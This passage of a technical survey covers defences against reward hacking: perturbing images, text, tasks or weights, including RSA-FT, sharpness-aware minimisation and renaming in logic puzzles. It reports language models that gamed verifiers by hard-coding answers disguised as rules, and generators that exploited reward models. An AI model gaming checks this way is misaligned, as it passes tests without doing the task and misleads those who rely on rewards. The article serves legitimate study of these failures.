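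Near the top of the spike, the reward curves downwards. With a second derivative of −400, the first component rises from 3 to 5.4, so the perturbed update pulls the image towards the exploit more strongly than the ordinary update does. Like a gradient penalty, the perturbed step may therefore fail to move a policy away from the spike if it is already close to the top.

The size of the shift, set by $\rho$, also matters. Kim and Sim tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and chose 0.01. If $\rho$ is the Euclidean length of the shift over a whole image with values from 0 to 1, a $\rho$ of 0.01 can change one colour value by about 2.5 of its 255 levels, or every value in a 512 by 512 image by about 0.003 of a level. Such a shift could flatten only extremely narrow spikes in the reward. If it helps, the reward's gradient must change direction over very short distances, unless their code measures $\rho$ on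 another scale.

Kim and Sim report that sharpness measured with a single step tracked the other quality scores better than sharpness measured with several. They do not claim that searching more thoroughly for the worst shift would help.

The method requires one more forward and backward pass through the reward model for each image. The trainer reuses the generated image, so the generator doesn't run again. Kim and Sim give no timings, but their version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 takes 50 denoising steps to make an image, so the extra passes through the reward model probably add little time.

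### Policy gradient methods see only the new score

A policy gradient trainer could also score $x_0+\delta$ instead of $x_0$, but it would not backpropagate the reward's gradient to the weights. The perturbation would only change how strongly the trainer reinforces each sample.

With GRPO, the worst shift affects the advantages only if it lowers some images' scores more than others'. In the earlier group of four images, the scores were 0.281, 0.283, 0.285 and 0.287. If the shift lowers the first three scores by 0.002 each and the last by 0.010, they become 0.279, 0.281, 0.283 and 0.277. The last image's advantage falls from 1.34 to −1.34, so training now makes it less likely. GRPO magnifies small differences in score, which helps the defence here but would do equal harm if the last image's score were sensitive to the shift for a harmless reason.

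Kim and Sim leave policy gradient methods and training on preference pairs to future work. They expect these methods to allow more flexible smoothing, since the reward is computed separately from the update. For example, a trainer could average a score over many noisy copies without storing anything for backpropagation, even when the reward is not differentiable.

### Averaging over random noise

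Kim and Sim did not test averaging over Gaussian noise, and the best evidence for it comes from classifiers. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculated how large a shift randomised smoothing can withstand. If the most common answer on the noisy copies has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up has probability $p_B$, the smoothed answer cannot change under any shift shorter than

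$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is 0.64. The result assumes nothing about the network, which is why it appeals to anyone who has to work with a fixed reward model.

A reward is a number, not a class, but a related result that Cohen and colleagues cite covers this case. For any reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the smoothed version $\hat r$ satisfies

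$$\Phi^{-1}\big(\hat r(x')\big) \le \Phi^{-1}\big(\hat r(x)\big) + \frac{\|x'-x\|}{\sigma}.$$

Moving an image with a smoothed score of 0.5 by a quarter of $\sigma$ therefore cannot raise that score above 0.60, however irregular the reward model is. After a move of three $\sigma$, the limit is 0.999, which barely restricts the score. A policy can drift much further than that during training, so the guarantee rules out sudden false gains but not slow ones.

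Stronger noise protects against larger perturbations but makes the network less accurate. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier was 67% accurate with $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0. A reward model would presumably also become less sensitive to fine detail, which is part of what makes a picture good.

The network must also work on noisy images. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes the need to train a model from scratch as a limitation of randomised smoothing. It discusses denoised smoothing, which cleans up the noisy copies before they are classified, as a way round this. The mathematical guarantee holds without retraining, but a reward model trained only on clean images might give noisy ones nearly meaningless scores.

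The exact average is also impossible to compute for a neural network, so the trainer has to estimate it from samples. Each noisy copy requires another pass through the reward model, while Kim and Sim's step requires only one extra pass in total.

### Averaging over crops and colour changes

People who generated pictures with CLIP averaged its scores over altered copies years before the current work on reward hacking. They kept an image generator fixed and adjusted its latent input to raise CLIP's score for how well the picture matched a prompt. *VQGAN-CLIP* (Crowson, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) describes a widely used version that has been public since 2021. At each step, it makes many copies of the picture, alters them with random crops, flips, noise, and changes of perspective and colour, and averages CLIP's score over all of them. Crowson and colleagues did this to get steadier gradients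 and did not present it as a defence against exploits. They found that it made pictures more coherent but often left patches of unwanted texture, so they added a penalty on large latent values.

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2021), in *FuseDream*, used a similar average specifically to stop the optimiser from fooling CLIP. Their score, AugCLIP, is

$$s_{\mathrm{AugCLIP}}(x,c) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[s_{\mathrm{CLIP}}(x',c)\big],$$

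where $\pi$ here describes random changes of colour, position and size, and random blanking of part of the image. An exploit has to fool CLIP on most of the altered copies at once, which is harder than fooling it on one picture. They also argue that these changes do little harm to an honest score, because CLIP saw varied colours and views in its own training. Gaussian noise does not have this advantage to the same degree.

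Two small tests compared AugCLIP with the ordinary CLIP score. In the first, a standard attack greatly raised a photograph's CLIP score with almost no visible change, but had little success against AugCLIP. The second started from a picture of a dog and optimised it for "a photo of a cat". Maximising CLIP raised the CLIP score but only changed the picture's colours slightly, leaving the dog in place. Maximising AugCLIP produced a white cat and raised the CLIP score by a similar amount, whereas maximising CLIP did not raise AugCLIP. The averaged score therefore still rewarded producing a cat, but not the slight colour changes that had raised the CLIP score.

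FuseDream's larger benchmark suggests that some over-optimisation remained, because its pictures matched their captions better than real photographs did by CLIP's measure but not by that of a separately trained model. The test was to pick the right caption for each picture from 100 options. CLIP picked correctly for 96–98% of FuseDream's pictures but only 83% of real photographs. The separate model picked correctly for 64–66% of FuseDream's pictures and 69% of the photographs. BigSleep, an earlier program that also optimised CLIP, scored only 29% with the separate model, so FuseDream was still a large improvement. But FuseDream also changed how the search began, so averaging may account for only part of the gain.

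These experiments adjusted one picture at a time and never changed the generator's weights. The results may not fully carry over to fine-tuning, where a policy has thousands of steps to learn patterns that survive every crop and colour change.

Augmentations reach neighbours that a small pixel shift cannot, such as the sideways moves that Dinh and colleagues described. Averaging over these moves should weaken exploits that depend on exact pixel positions. However, the trainer has to choose augmentations that suit the prompt. A horizontal flip makes written words unreadable and puts the cat on the wrong side in "a cat to the left of a dog", while a crop can remove an object named in the prompt. Crowson and colleagues recognised the risk from crops but saw no problems in practice.

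### Small changes to text

Tokens are discrete, so a trainer can't change one slightly the way one can change a pixel. The closest equivalent is to perturb the embeddings, the vectors of numbers that the reward model turns tokens into before processing them. A trainer could add random noise to these vectors, or compute the reward's gradient with respect to them and step against it as Kim and Sim do with images.

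The shifted vectors would usually match no real text, so the trainer would learn whether the reward model's score is stable, but not whether a similar answer would also score well. The method requires access to the reward model's internals, so it cannot work with a rule-based reward or with a judge that returns only a grade. Because no gradient passes back through sampled tokens, the perturbation could affect only the score.

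Paraphrasing the answer avoids these problems. Another language model paraphrases each answer, the reward model scores the paraphrases, and training uses their average or lowest score as the reward. Suppose an honest answer scores 7 and an answer full of stray symbols scores 9. The honest answer's paraphrases average 6.9, but the other answer's paraphrases leave out the symbols and average only 4, so the honest answer ranks higher. Paraphrasing probably wouldn't remove broad exploits such as flattery.

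The paraphrasing model introduces its own errors. It may correct a mistake in a sample, so that the policy is rewarded for work it did not do, or alter a number or a line of code, so that a correct answer loses its reward. It must also generate at least one new text for every sample, which would take a lot of compute for long chains of reasoning.

### Changing the task instead of the answer

When a program checks the answer, the trainer can keep the answer and change the problem it must solve. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, measured how this affects reward hacking during training. Their tasks describe several trains and their cars, and label each train as eastbound or westbound. The model must find a general rule, such as "a train is eastbound if it has a red car", and write it as a short logic program.

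The ordinary checker runs the program and confirms that it labels every train correctly. A model can pass by listing the answers, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is westbound". Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example one that labels a train eastbound if it contains any of several cars identified by name.

Helff and colleagues run the same program on a second version of the task in which every train and car has a new name but the colours and other attributes are unchanged. A real rule works equally well on both versions, whereas a list of the old names fails on the second because those names no longer exist.

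They trained two copies of Olmo-3 7B for about 500 steps with identical settings except for the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, the rewards on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. After that, the reward on the original tasks kept rising while the reward on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. In the copy that trained on renamed tasks, the gap stayed near zero.

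The gap in the first copy is good evidence that the ordinary checker caused the hacking. The second copy's lack of a gap is less informative, because a program that works after renaming will nearly always work before it. Some cheating could also pass both checks. For example, a program could list all the attributes of each eastbound train, without using names, and still miss the general rule. Helff and colleagues used one kind of puzzle and one 7-billion-parameter model for this experiment, and they leave open whether the result holds elsewhere.

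They also used renaming to test finished models on 1,000 tasks. GPT-5 mini used no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and more than 80 at high. Olmo-3 32B used none, but Olmo-3.1 32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning for longer, used 13. The models they believed had not been trained on checkable rewards used none. This comparison is weaker evidence than the training experiment because the models differ in other ways and OpenAI's training methods are only partly known.

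A genuine solution still works after any renaming, however drastic, so the trainer doesn't have to balance protection against accuracy, as they would with Gaussian noise. But someone must know in advance which changes should leave the correct answer intact. That is easy for arbitrary names in a logic puzzle and much harder for an essay or a conversation.

A developer can also look for such weaknesses before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes fuzzing, in which a program feeds a checker many deliberately faulty outputs to see which ones it accepts. Fuzzing might reveal, for instance, that a code checker accepts printed text as proof that a function works. The developer can then repair the reward. Renaming during training, by contrast, blocks the exploit without anyone having to find an example of it.

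### Noise for exploration

Some trainers perturb prompts for a different reason. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) wanted image generators to produce more varied samples, because a policy cannot learn from a good picture it never generates. When they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion with the ordinary method on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike", the model never generated a picture with a bicycle and learned to change the style instead.

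DiffExp picks a random word in the prompt and increases its weight by up to 20%, so that different samples emphasise different parts of the prompt. It also changes the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt steers each denoising step. The scale starts very low to allow more variety, then returns to its normal value to keep the picture clear. Chae and colleagues used DiffExp for the first three quarters of fine-tuning and needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward.

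Like the sampling noise in Flow-GRPO, DiffExp does not reduce the reward for an exploit. More varied sampling could even help a policy find exploits sooner. Chae and colleagues checked for exploits with ImageReward, a preference model not used in training. When they trained on another preference model, PickScore, the ImageReward score was 1.46 with DiffExp and 1.24 without it for a policy gradient method, and 0.95 with it and 0.75 without it for a reward backpropagation method. They take this as a sign that the pictures improved. The result is reassuring, but ImageReward is also a learned model and may share some of PickScore's errors.

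## Perturbing the weights in the worst direction

Shifting the weights changes the policy before it generates any samples, so all its outputs change a little at once. This suits language models as well as image generators because, unlike tokens, weights can change by small amounts. The worst-case methods update the policy using the gradient computed at the shifted weights.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

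Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, introduced SAM to help image classifiers do better on new data. They minimise a training loss $L$, so lower values are better, and the worst shift is the one that raises the loss most:

$$\min_\theta\; \max_{\|\epsilon\| \le \rho} L(\theta+\epsilon).$$

Each SAM update has two steps:

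1. The trainer computes the gradient of the loss on a batch of examples and moves the weights uphill by a distance $\rho$, to $\theta' = \theta + \rho\,\nabla L(\theta)/\|\nabla L(\theta)\|$.
2. It computes the gradient of the same batch at $\theta'$, returns to the original weights and applies that gradient there: $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta')$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

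The shift in the weights is temporary and does not remain in the finished model. As in the image-space step, the trainer treats the shift as a constant. Foret and colleagues left out the second-derivative term to save time. To their surprise, performance got worse when they put it back in an early experiment.

SAM needs two gradients per update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. To compensate, Foret and colleagues trained the ordinary runs for twice as long. SAM still reduced one network's error rate on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, from 2.2% to 1.6%. It worked better when each processor computed its own shift from its part of the batch than when all the processors shared one shift.

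### Shifting an image generator's weights

With a reward, higher values are better, so the worst shift goes downhill. Kim and Sim train the generator on

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\Big[\min_{\|\epsilon\| < \rho_\omega} r\big(x_0(x_T,c;\theta+\epsilon),\,c\big)\Big],$$

where $\rho_\omega$ is the perturbation radius for the weights. One round of training works as follows:

1. The generator makes an image from random noise $x_T$ and a prompt $c$, and the reward model scores it.
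2. Backpropagation through the reward model and the generator gives the gradient of the score with respect to the generator's weights. The trainer shifts those weights by $\epsilon = -\rho_\omega\,\nabla_\theta r/\|\nabla_\theta r\|$.
3. The shifted generator makes a second image from the same noise and prompt, and the reward model scores that one too.
4. The trainer applies the gradient of the second score to the original weights, treating $\epsilon$ as a constant.

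Kim and Sim perturb only the generator's weights, so the same reward model scores images from a slightly worse generator. They nevertheless describe the result as a flattened reward model.

Their formula gives each image its own worst shift, which would require a separate copy of the shifted weights for every image in a batch. Using the batch's average gradient gives one shift for all the images, so it requires only one shifted copy. This is a milder test, because the shift that does the most harm on average is rarely the worst one for every image.

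A weight shift also tests different neighbours of an image than a pixel shift does, because it can only change the image in ways that the generator can produce. Suppose the earlier two-value image, with its reward gradient of $(3, 4)$, comes from a generator with two weights. Raising the first weight by one unit raises the first image value by 10, and raising the second by one unit raises the second value by only 0.1. The gradient with respect to the weights is then $(30, 0.4)$. With a radius of 0.01, nearly the whole shift goes into the first weight, and the image moves by about $(-0.1, -0.00001)$. A pixel shift with the same radius moved it by $(-0.006, -0.008)$.

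The weight shift therefore tests the first direction much harder and barely tests the second. This helps if the policy mostly finds exploits in directions where its outputs move easily, which seems likely because training moves fastest there. The test would miss an exploit in a direction that the weights control only weakly.

Kim and Sim train the generator with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds to them the product of two small trainable matrices. This brings back the scaling problem that Dinh and colleagues described, because multiplying one matrix by 10 and dividing the other by 10 leaves the generator unchanged but changes the gradient. Kim and Sim tried the same three radii for the weights as for the image and again chose 0.01, but the best radius could be different if the matrices were scaled differently.

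### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues use a penalty instead of a fixed radius. Their objective is

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training software usually minimises a loss, so let $L = -J$. The gradient of $\|\nabla L\|^2$ is $2H\nabla L$, where $H$ is now the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. This matrix is far too large to compute for a language model, but the trainer only needs its product with the gradient.

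Ackermann and colleagues estimate that product with a method from Karakida, Takase and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning*. The trainer takes a small step uphill, computes the gradient again and divides the change by the step size:

$$D = \frac{\nabla L(\theta') - \nabla L(\theta)}{\varepsilon} \approx H\,\nabla L(\theta), \qquad \theta' = \theta + \varepsilon\,\nabla L(\theta).$$

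Here $\varepsilon$ is a number that sets the step size, unlike the shift vector $\epsilon$ above. Training already computes $\nabla L(\theta)$, so the estimate requires only one more gradient.

Backpropagating through the gradient calculation gives the product exactly. Karakida and colleagues count about nine matrix multiplications per layer for this exact method and six for the estimate. In their tests on image classifiers, the estimate also led to better accuracy on new data. They show that the estimate averages the curvature along the step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$, so a larger $\varepsilon$ includes curvature farther from $\theta$, while the exact method uses only the curvature at $\theta$.

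Ackermann and colleagues then update the weights by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\Big(\nabla L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,D\Big).$$

Substituting the formula for $D$ and collecting terms turns the bracket into a mixture of two gradients:

$$\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{2\varepsilon}\Big)\nabla L(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2\varepsilon}\,\nabla L(\theta').$$

If $\gamma = 2\varepsilon$, the ordinary gradient drops out and only the gradient at the shifted weights remains. This is the SAM update, except that the shift has length $\varepsilon\|\nabla L\|$ instead of a fixed length $\rho$. Written in terms of the reward, the same update is

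$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\Big[\Big(1-\frac{\gamma}{2\varepsilon}\Big)\nabla J(\theta) + \frac{\gamma}{2\varepsilon}\,\nabla J\big(\theta - \varepsilon\nabla J(\theta)\big)\Big].$$

The trainer steps down the reward to find the second gradient, then moves the original weights up the reward using the mixture.

Published values of $\gamma$ are hard to compare because the constants differ. Karakida and colleagues put a factor of one half in the penalty, so their version matches SAM when $\gamma = \varepsilon$. Ackermann and colleagues' pseudocode also uses $\gamma/\varepsilon$, but their equation uses $\gamma/(2\varepsilon)$. Differentiating their objective exactly would give $2\gamma D$, four times the term in the equation. These factors matter when copying a value of $\gamma$ from one paper into another's code, but not when tuning $\gamma$ by trial.

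The difference between the pseudocode and the equation affects how to read the reported settings. The mathematics experiments set both $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ to 0.001. With these values, the pseudocode gives SAM with an unnormalised step, whereas the equation gives an equal mixture of the ordinary and shifted gradients. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on preferences, $\gamma$ was 0.03 and $\varepsilon$ was unchanged. The equation then gives the shifted gradient a weight of 15 and the ordinary one a weight of −14. Because the second weight is negative, the trainer extrapolates beyond the shifted gradient, which makes the penalty much stronger than in SAM with the same step.

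### How curvature changes the update

Consider a single weight $\theta$ with loss $L = \tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, gradient $a\theta$ and curvature $a$. Let $\theta = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 2\varepsilon$, so that the update uses only the shifted gradient.

| Curvature $a$ | Ordinary gradient | Shifted weight $\theta'$ | Gradient at $\theta'$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
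| 1 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The shift multiplies the gradient by $1+\varepsilon a$, which doubles the gradient in the sharp case and increases it by only 10% in the flat one. The larger gradient pulls the weight towards the bottom of the sharp valley, which is the opposite of what the penalty is meant to do. But if the learning rate is large enough, the pull is too strong for the weight to settle there.

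Suppose the learning rate is 0.15. With the ordinary gradient, the weight in the sharp valley goes from 1 to −0.5 and then to 0.25, so it converges. With the shifted gradient, it goes from 1 to −2 and then to 4, and leaves the valley. In the flat valley, the shifted gradient takes the weight from 1 to 0.835, and it still converges. At this learning rate, the penalty makes the sharp minimum unstable but keeps the flat one stable.

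Like the image shift, the penalty slows the approach to a narrow reward peak. At the foot of the peak, the loss curves downwards, so $a$ is negative. With $a = -5$, the shifted gradient is half the ordinary one, so the policy climbs at half the speed. If $a$ is below −10, the gradient changes sign and the policy moves away from the peak, even though the reward rises towards it. For other values of $\gamma$, the gradient is multiplied by $1+\gamma a/2$, so the update reverses when the curvature is below about −67 at $\gamma = 0.03$, and below −2,000 at $\gamma = 0.001$.

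A valley whose sides become gentler along its length shows how the penalty can favour one good solution over another. Let $u$ be the distance from the valley floor and $v$ the position along it, with $L = \tfrac{1}{2}a(v)\,u^2$, so the loss is zero everywhere on the floor. The gradient along the valley is $\tfrac{1}{2}a'(v)\,u^2$, which pushes the weights towards the flatter end. The uphill step multiplies $u$ by $1+\varepsilon a$, which strengthens this push by roughly the square of that factor. With the numbers above, the push becomes about four times as strong where the curvature is 10, but only 1.2 times as strong where it is 1. Random variation between batches keeps the weights slightly off the floor, so the push continues after the loss has stopped improving.

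Standard SAM behaves differently because its step has a fixed length. If $\rho = 0.1$, the single weight moves from 1 to 1.1 whatever the curvature, and both gradients grow by 10%. Curvature matters only when several weights share the shift. If one model contains both directions, the steep one takes nearly all of the shift, and its gradient grows by about 10% while the flat one's grows by 1%. SAM also moves the weights the same distance near an optimum, whereas the step in gradient regularisation shrinks with the gradient.

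These examples use plain gradient descent, but both research teams train with versions of Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by an average of its recent size. If the penalty doubled a weight's gradient at every step, Adam would cancel the doubling. The examples therefore probably overstate the penalty's influence in real training, though it still has an effect when the multiplier varies between steps or reverses the gradient.

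### Choices made for language models

Ackermann and colleagues perturb only the weights in the transformer blocks, the repeated layers that do most of the processing. They don't perturb the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors, or the output layer, which turns vectors into token probabilities. They report that this restriction made training more stable.

They also clip the gradients, shortening any that exceed a maximum length. The maximum is 10 for both the gradient that sets the shift and the gradient at the shifted weights, and 1 for the final combination. Without clipping, a sudden spike in the gradient would push the weights far from the policy under test, because the shift is proportional to the gradient.

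With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and a limit of 10, the whole shift has a length of at most 0.01. In a model with half a billion weights, the typical change per weight is then about 0.0000005. Karakida and colleagues got their best results on image classifiers with an $\varepsilon$ of around 0.1, and found the calculation numerically unstable when the step was too small. Rounding could also be a problem for language models, because such a small change to a typical weight would usually be lost in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. The trainer therefore needs to apply the shift at higher precision.

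The most consequential choice is to reuse the sampled answers. $J$ is the average reward of answers that the policy generates, so its gradient at the shifted weights should come from answers generated by the shifted policy. Ackermann and colleagues instead keep the unshifted policy's answers and their scores. They could have corrected for this with importance sampling, which gives more weight to answers that the shifted policy is more likely than the unshifted one to generate, but they found the correction unnecessary in practice.

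Reusing answers changes what the penalty measures. Take the earlier example of a policy that earns 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so that its expected reward has slope $p(1-p)$, and let the log-odds of answering correctly be its only weight. If a shift lowers $p$ from 0.9 to 0.8, the true slope rises from 0.09 to 0.16. With the old answers, 90% are correct and have an advantage of 0.1, while 10% are wrong and have an advantage of −0.9. The estimated slope at the shifted weight is

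$$0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.1 \times (-0.9) \times (-0.8) = 0.09.$$

This equals the slope before the shift, so $D$ is zero and the penalty does nothing, even though the expected reward is curved. In a real language model, the log-odds are not linear in the weights, so the two gradients will usually differ. But the difference reflects how the probabilities of the old answers respond to the weights, and it contains no information about whether the shifted policy would write answers that score worse. Kim and Sim's method tests this for images, because the shifted generator makes a new image and the reward model scores it.

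The practical method therefore departs from the theory about flat maxima of $J$, and the case for it has to rest mainly on experiments.

In return, the penalty adds very little to the running time. Ackermann and colleagues ran their experiments on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, with eight GH200 GPUs. Generating the answers took 7.4 seconds on average, and the policy update took 60 milliseconds without the penalty and 150 milliseconds with it. The penalty therefore raised the total from 7.46 to 7.55 seconds, or about 1%. Generating new answers from the shifted weights would have roughly doubled the total. Avoiding that step would save proportionally less time with short answers or very large batches, where the update takes up more of the total.

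### Shifting the weights and the image together

Kim and Sim's full method, Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning (RSA-FT), combines the weight shift with the earlier shift of the finished image. It trains on

$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{c,\,x_T}\Big[r\big(x_0(x_T,c;\theta+\epsilon)+\delta,\;c\big)\Big],$$

with both shifts computed in one step each:

1. The generator makes an image with its original weights, and the reward model scores it.
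2. The trainer uses the gradient of this score with respect to the image to compute $\delta$, and the gradient with respect to the weights to compute $\epsilon$.
3. The generator makes a second image with weights $\theta+\epsilon$, and the trainer adds $\delta$ to it.
4. The reward model scores the result, and the trainer applies the gradient of that score to the original weights.

In the two-value example, the weight shift moves the image by about $(-0.1, -0.00001)$ and $\delta$ moves it by $(-0.006, -0.008)$. The reward model therefore scores an image about $(-0.106, -0.008)$ away from the original. Nearly all of the movement in the second direction comes from $\delta$.

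The trainer computes $\delta$ on the first image but adds it to the second, so $\delta$ may not be the worst shift for the image that the reward model finally scores. The mismatch should be small if the two images are nearly the same. If the weight shift changes the image a lot, $\delta$ could point in a less harmful direction, or even raise the score. Recomputing $\delta$ on the second image would fix this but would need another pass through the reward model.

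Kim and Sim point to a precedent in image classification, Adversarial Weight Perturbation, which shifts both the input and the weights of the same classifier. RSA-FT instead shifts the weights of the generator and the input of the reward model.

Under Kim and Sim's equations, a single backward pass per image can supply the shifts to both the image and the generator's weights, because backpropagation reaches the image first.

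| What the trainer shifts | Images generated | Passes forward and back through the reward model | Backward passes through the generator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The image | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| The weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Both | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Adding the image shift when the weights are already shifted therefore takes almost no extra computation, but adding the weight shift when the images are already shifted takes much more, because the generator must run its whole denoising process again. Gradient regularisation for language models avoids the equivalent computation only by reusing answers it has already generated.

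## Experiments on image generators

Kim and Sim's tests of RSA-FT are the main experiments on perturbation in image generators. Kim and Sim ran four existing reward backpropagation methods with and without shifting the finished image and the generator's weights. With both shifts, the generators scored higher on three automatic measures in all 18 comparisons. It is harder to tell whether RSA-FT removed exploits or just made the training more effective.

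### Four methods and four generators

The four methods differ in which denoising steps receive the reward's gradient:

- DRaFT, in the version that Kim and Sim chose, trains only the last step.
- AlignProp trains a random number of final steps, from none to all of them.
- ReFL stops at a random point in the last quarter of the process and estimates the finished image from there in a single jump.
- DRTune makes the same kind of jump from a random point in the last 40% of the process, and passes the gradient through only one step in ten, evenly spaced.

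Hong and colleagues mention an earlier hypothesis that methods such as ReFL and DRaFT are especially prone to reward hacking because they use the reward's gradient directly. If the hypothesis is right, these methods are well suited to testing a defence.

Kim and Sim applied all four methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5), the oldest and smallest generator they tested. On the three larger generators, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX.1-dev, they used only ReFL and DRTune, which they describe as stable. They left out DRaFT and AlignProp, the two methods in which they report mild reward hacking.

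The proxy reward was always HPSv2, a version of the preference model HPS. After training, the researchers scored pictures for prompts from DrawBench, a general benchmark, and from the test set of HPD, the dataset that accompanies HPSv2. They reported the proxy score from HPSv2.1 and checked quality with PickScore and ImageReward, two preference models not used in the main training runs. Seventeen people also compared some of the pictures.

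### Sharpness and image quality

Kim and Sim first examined whether images are worse where the reward is sharper. They fine-tuned SD1.5 with DRaFT and tracked the reward's sharpness at the generated images, along with PickScore and ImageReward. Sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore (−0.802) and ImageReward (−0.669).

These correlations follow one kind of training run over time, and any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated. If sharpness rises from 1 to 2, 3 and 4 at successive checkpoints while PickScore falls from 21.0 to 20.9, 20.8 and 20.7, their correlation is −1. But PickScore would have the same correlation with the number of training steps, and could have it with the distance from the original model. The measured correlations fit Kim and Sim's hypothesis, but they fit equally well with the view that too much training harms the pictures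 and also happens to raise sharpness.

A stronger test would compare images with the same HPSv2 score, or separate runs stopped at the same step, and check whether higher sharpness goes with lower quality. Kim and Sim also chose their single-step measure of sharpness because it correlated best with quality, which probably inflates the correlations slightly. They do not report sharpness for generators trained with RSA-FT, so it is unclear whether the method lowers sharpness.

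### Results on Stable Diffusion 1.5

Kim and Sim also ran each method with only one of the two shifts. These are the scores on the HPD prompts, where the original SD1.5 scored 23.57 on HPSv2.1, 20.55 on PickScore and −0.069 on ImageReward.

| Method | What the trainer shifts | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DRaFT | Nothing | 26.87 | 20.67 | 0.126 |
| | Samples | 27.30 | 20.82 | 0.182 |
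| | Weights | 27.83 | 20.78 | 0.157 |
| | Both | 28.28 | 20.91 | 0.191 |
| AlignProp | Nothing | 25.12 | 20.35 | 0.032 |
| | Samples | 30.98 | 21.22 | 0.453 |
| | Weights | 31.56 | 21.43 | 0.511 |
| | Both | 32.02 | 21.53 | 0.528 |
| ReFL | Nothing | 34.95 | 21.96 | 0.794 |
| | Samples | 35.67 | 22.01 | 0.868 |
| | Weights | 35.77 | 22.01 | 0.882 |
| | Both | 35.81 | 22.13 | 0.932 |
| DRTune | Nothing | 34.93 | 21.91 | 0.842 |
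| | Samples | 35.09 | 21.83 | 0.878 |
| | Weights | 34.81 | 21.83 | 0.853 |
| | Both | 35.57 | 21.92 | 0.903 |

AlignProp gained by far the most from the perturbations. Its HPSv2.1 score rose from 25.12 to 32.02, and the other two scores also rose. But without them, AlignProp had barely learned to raise the reward, gaining about 1.5 points over the original model, while ReFL gained more than 11 with the same reward model. AlignProp's low starting score therefore looks more like a failure to optimise the proxy than over-optimisation. RSA-FT may have helped by steadying an unreliable gradient, since AlignProp often passes the gradient through dozens of steps, but Kim and Sim do not test this.

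The choice of fine-tuning method also mattered more than the perturbation. ReFL without perturbation beat both DRaFT with RSA-FT and AlignProp with RSA-FT on all three scores.

The DRTune results contradict Kim and Sim's claim that each perturbation improves every score. Either shift alone lowered PickScore from 21.91 to 21.83, and shifting only the weights also lowered HPSv2.1. Kim and Sim report no repeated runs, so these small drops could be due to chance. So could the smallest gains, such as the 0.01 rise in DRTune's PickScore with both shifts.

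They also describe the combination as synergistic, but on HPSv2.1 the combined gain was clearly larger than the sum of the separate gains only for DRTune. For AlignProp, the separate gains were 5.86 and 6.44, and the combined gain was 6.90. For ReFL, the separate gains were 0.72 and 0.82, and the combined gain was 0.86. The two shifts seem to have largely overlapping effects in these cases. The image shift alone, which takes much less computation, provided about 85% of the combined HPSv2.1 gain for AlignProp and ReFL, but only 25–30% for DRaFT and DRTune.

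Some of the published figures are inconsistent. For DRTune with both shifts, the main results table gives an ImageReward score of 1.452, but the text and the ablation table give 0.903. The lower figure is more plausible, because 1.452 would be the highest ImageReward score in the paper, above those of much stronger generators. The main table also gives 0.903 instead of 0.932 for ReFL with both shifts, and an HPSv2.1 score of 24.93 instead of 25.12 for AlignProp alone. The version in the CVPR proceedings has the same main-table figures and the same conflict between 1.452 and 0.903. None of the discrepancies changes the direction of a result.

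### Larger generators and the perturbation radius

Kim and Sim tested three radii for each shift on SD3, using DRTune and the HPD prompts. Readers can compare these results with those from the separate run that used both shifts.

| Training on SD3 | HPSv2.1 | PickScore | ImageReward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 30.48 | 22.40 | 1.123 |
| DRTune alone | 31.31 | 22.33 | 1.162 |
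| Image shift, radius 0.1 | 31.20 | 22.25 | 1.171 |
| Image shift, radius 0.01 | 31.50 | 22.40 | 1.196 |
| Image shift, radius 0.001 | 31.29 | 22.39 | 1.185 |
| Weight shift, radius 0.1 | 31.65 | 22.39 | 1.182 |
| Weight shift, radius 0.01 | 32.01 | 22.48 | 1.207 |
| Weight shift, radius 0.001 | 31.56 | 22.40 | 1.189 |
| Both shifts, radius 0.01 | 31.86 | 22.41 | 1.212 |

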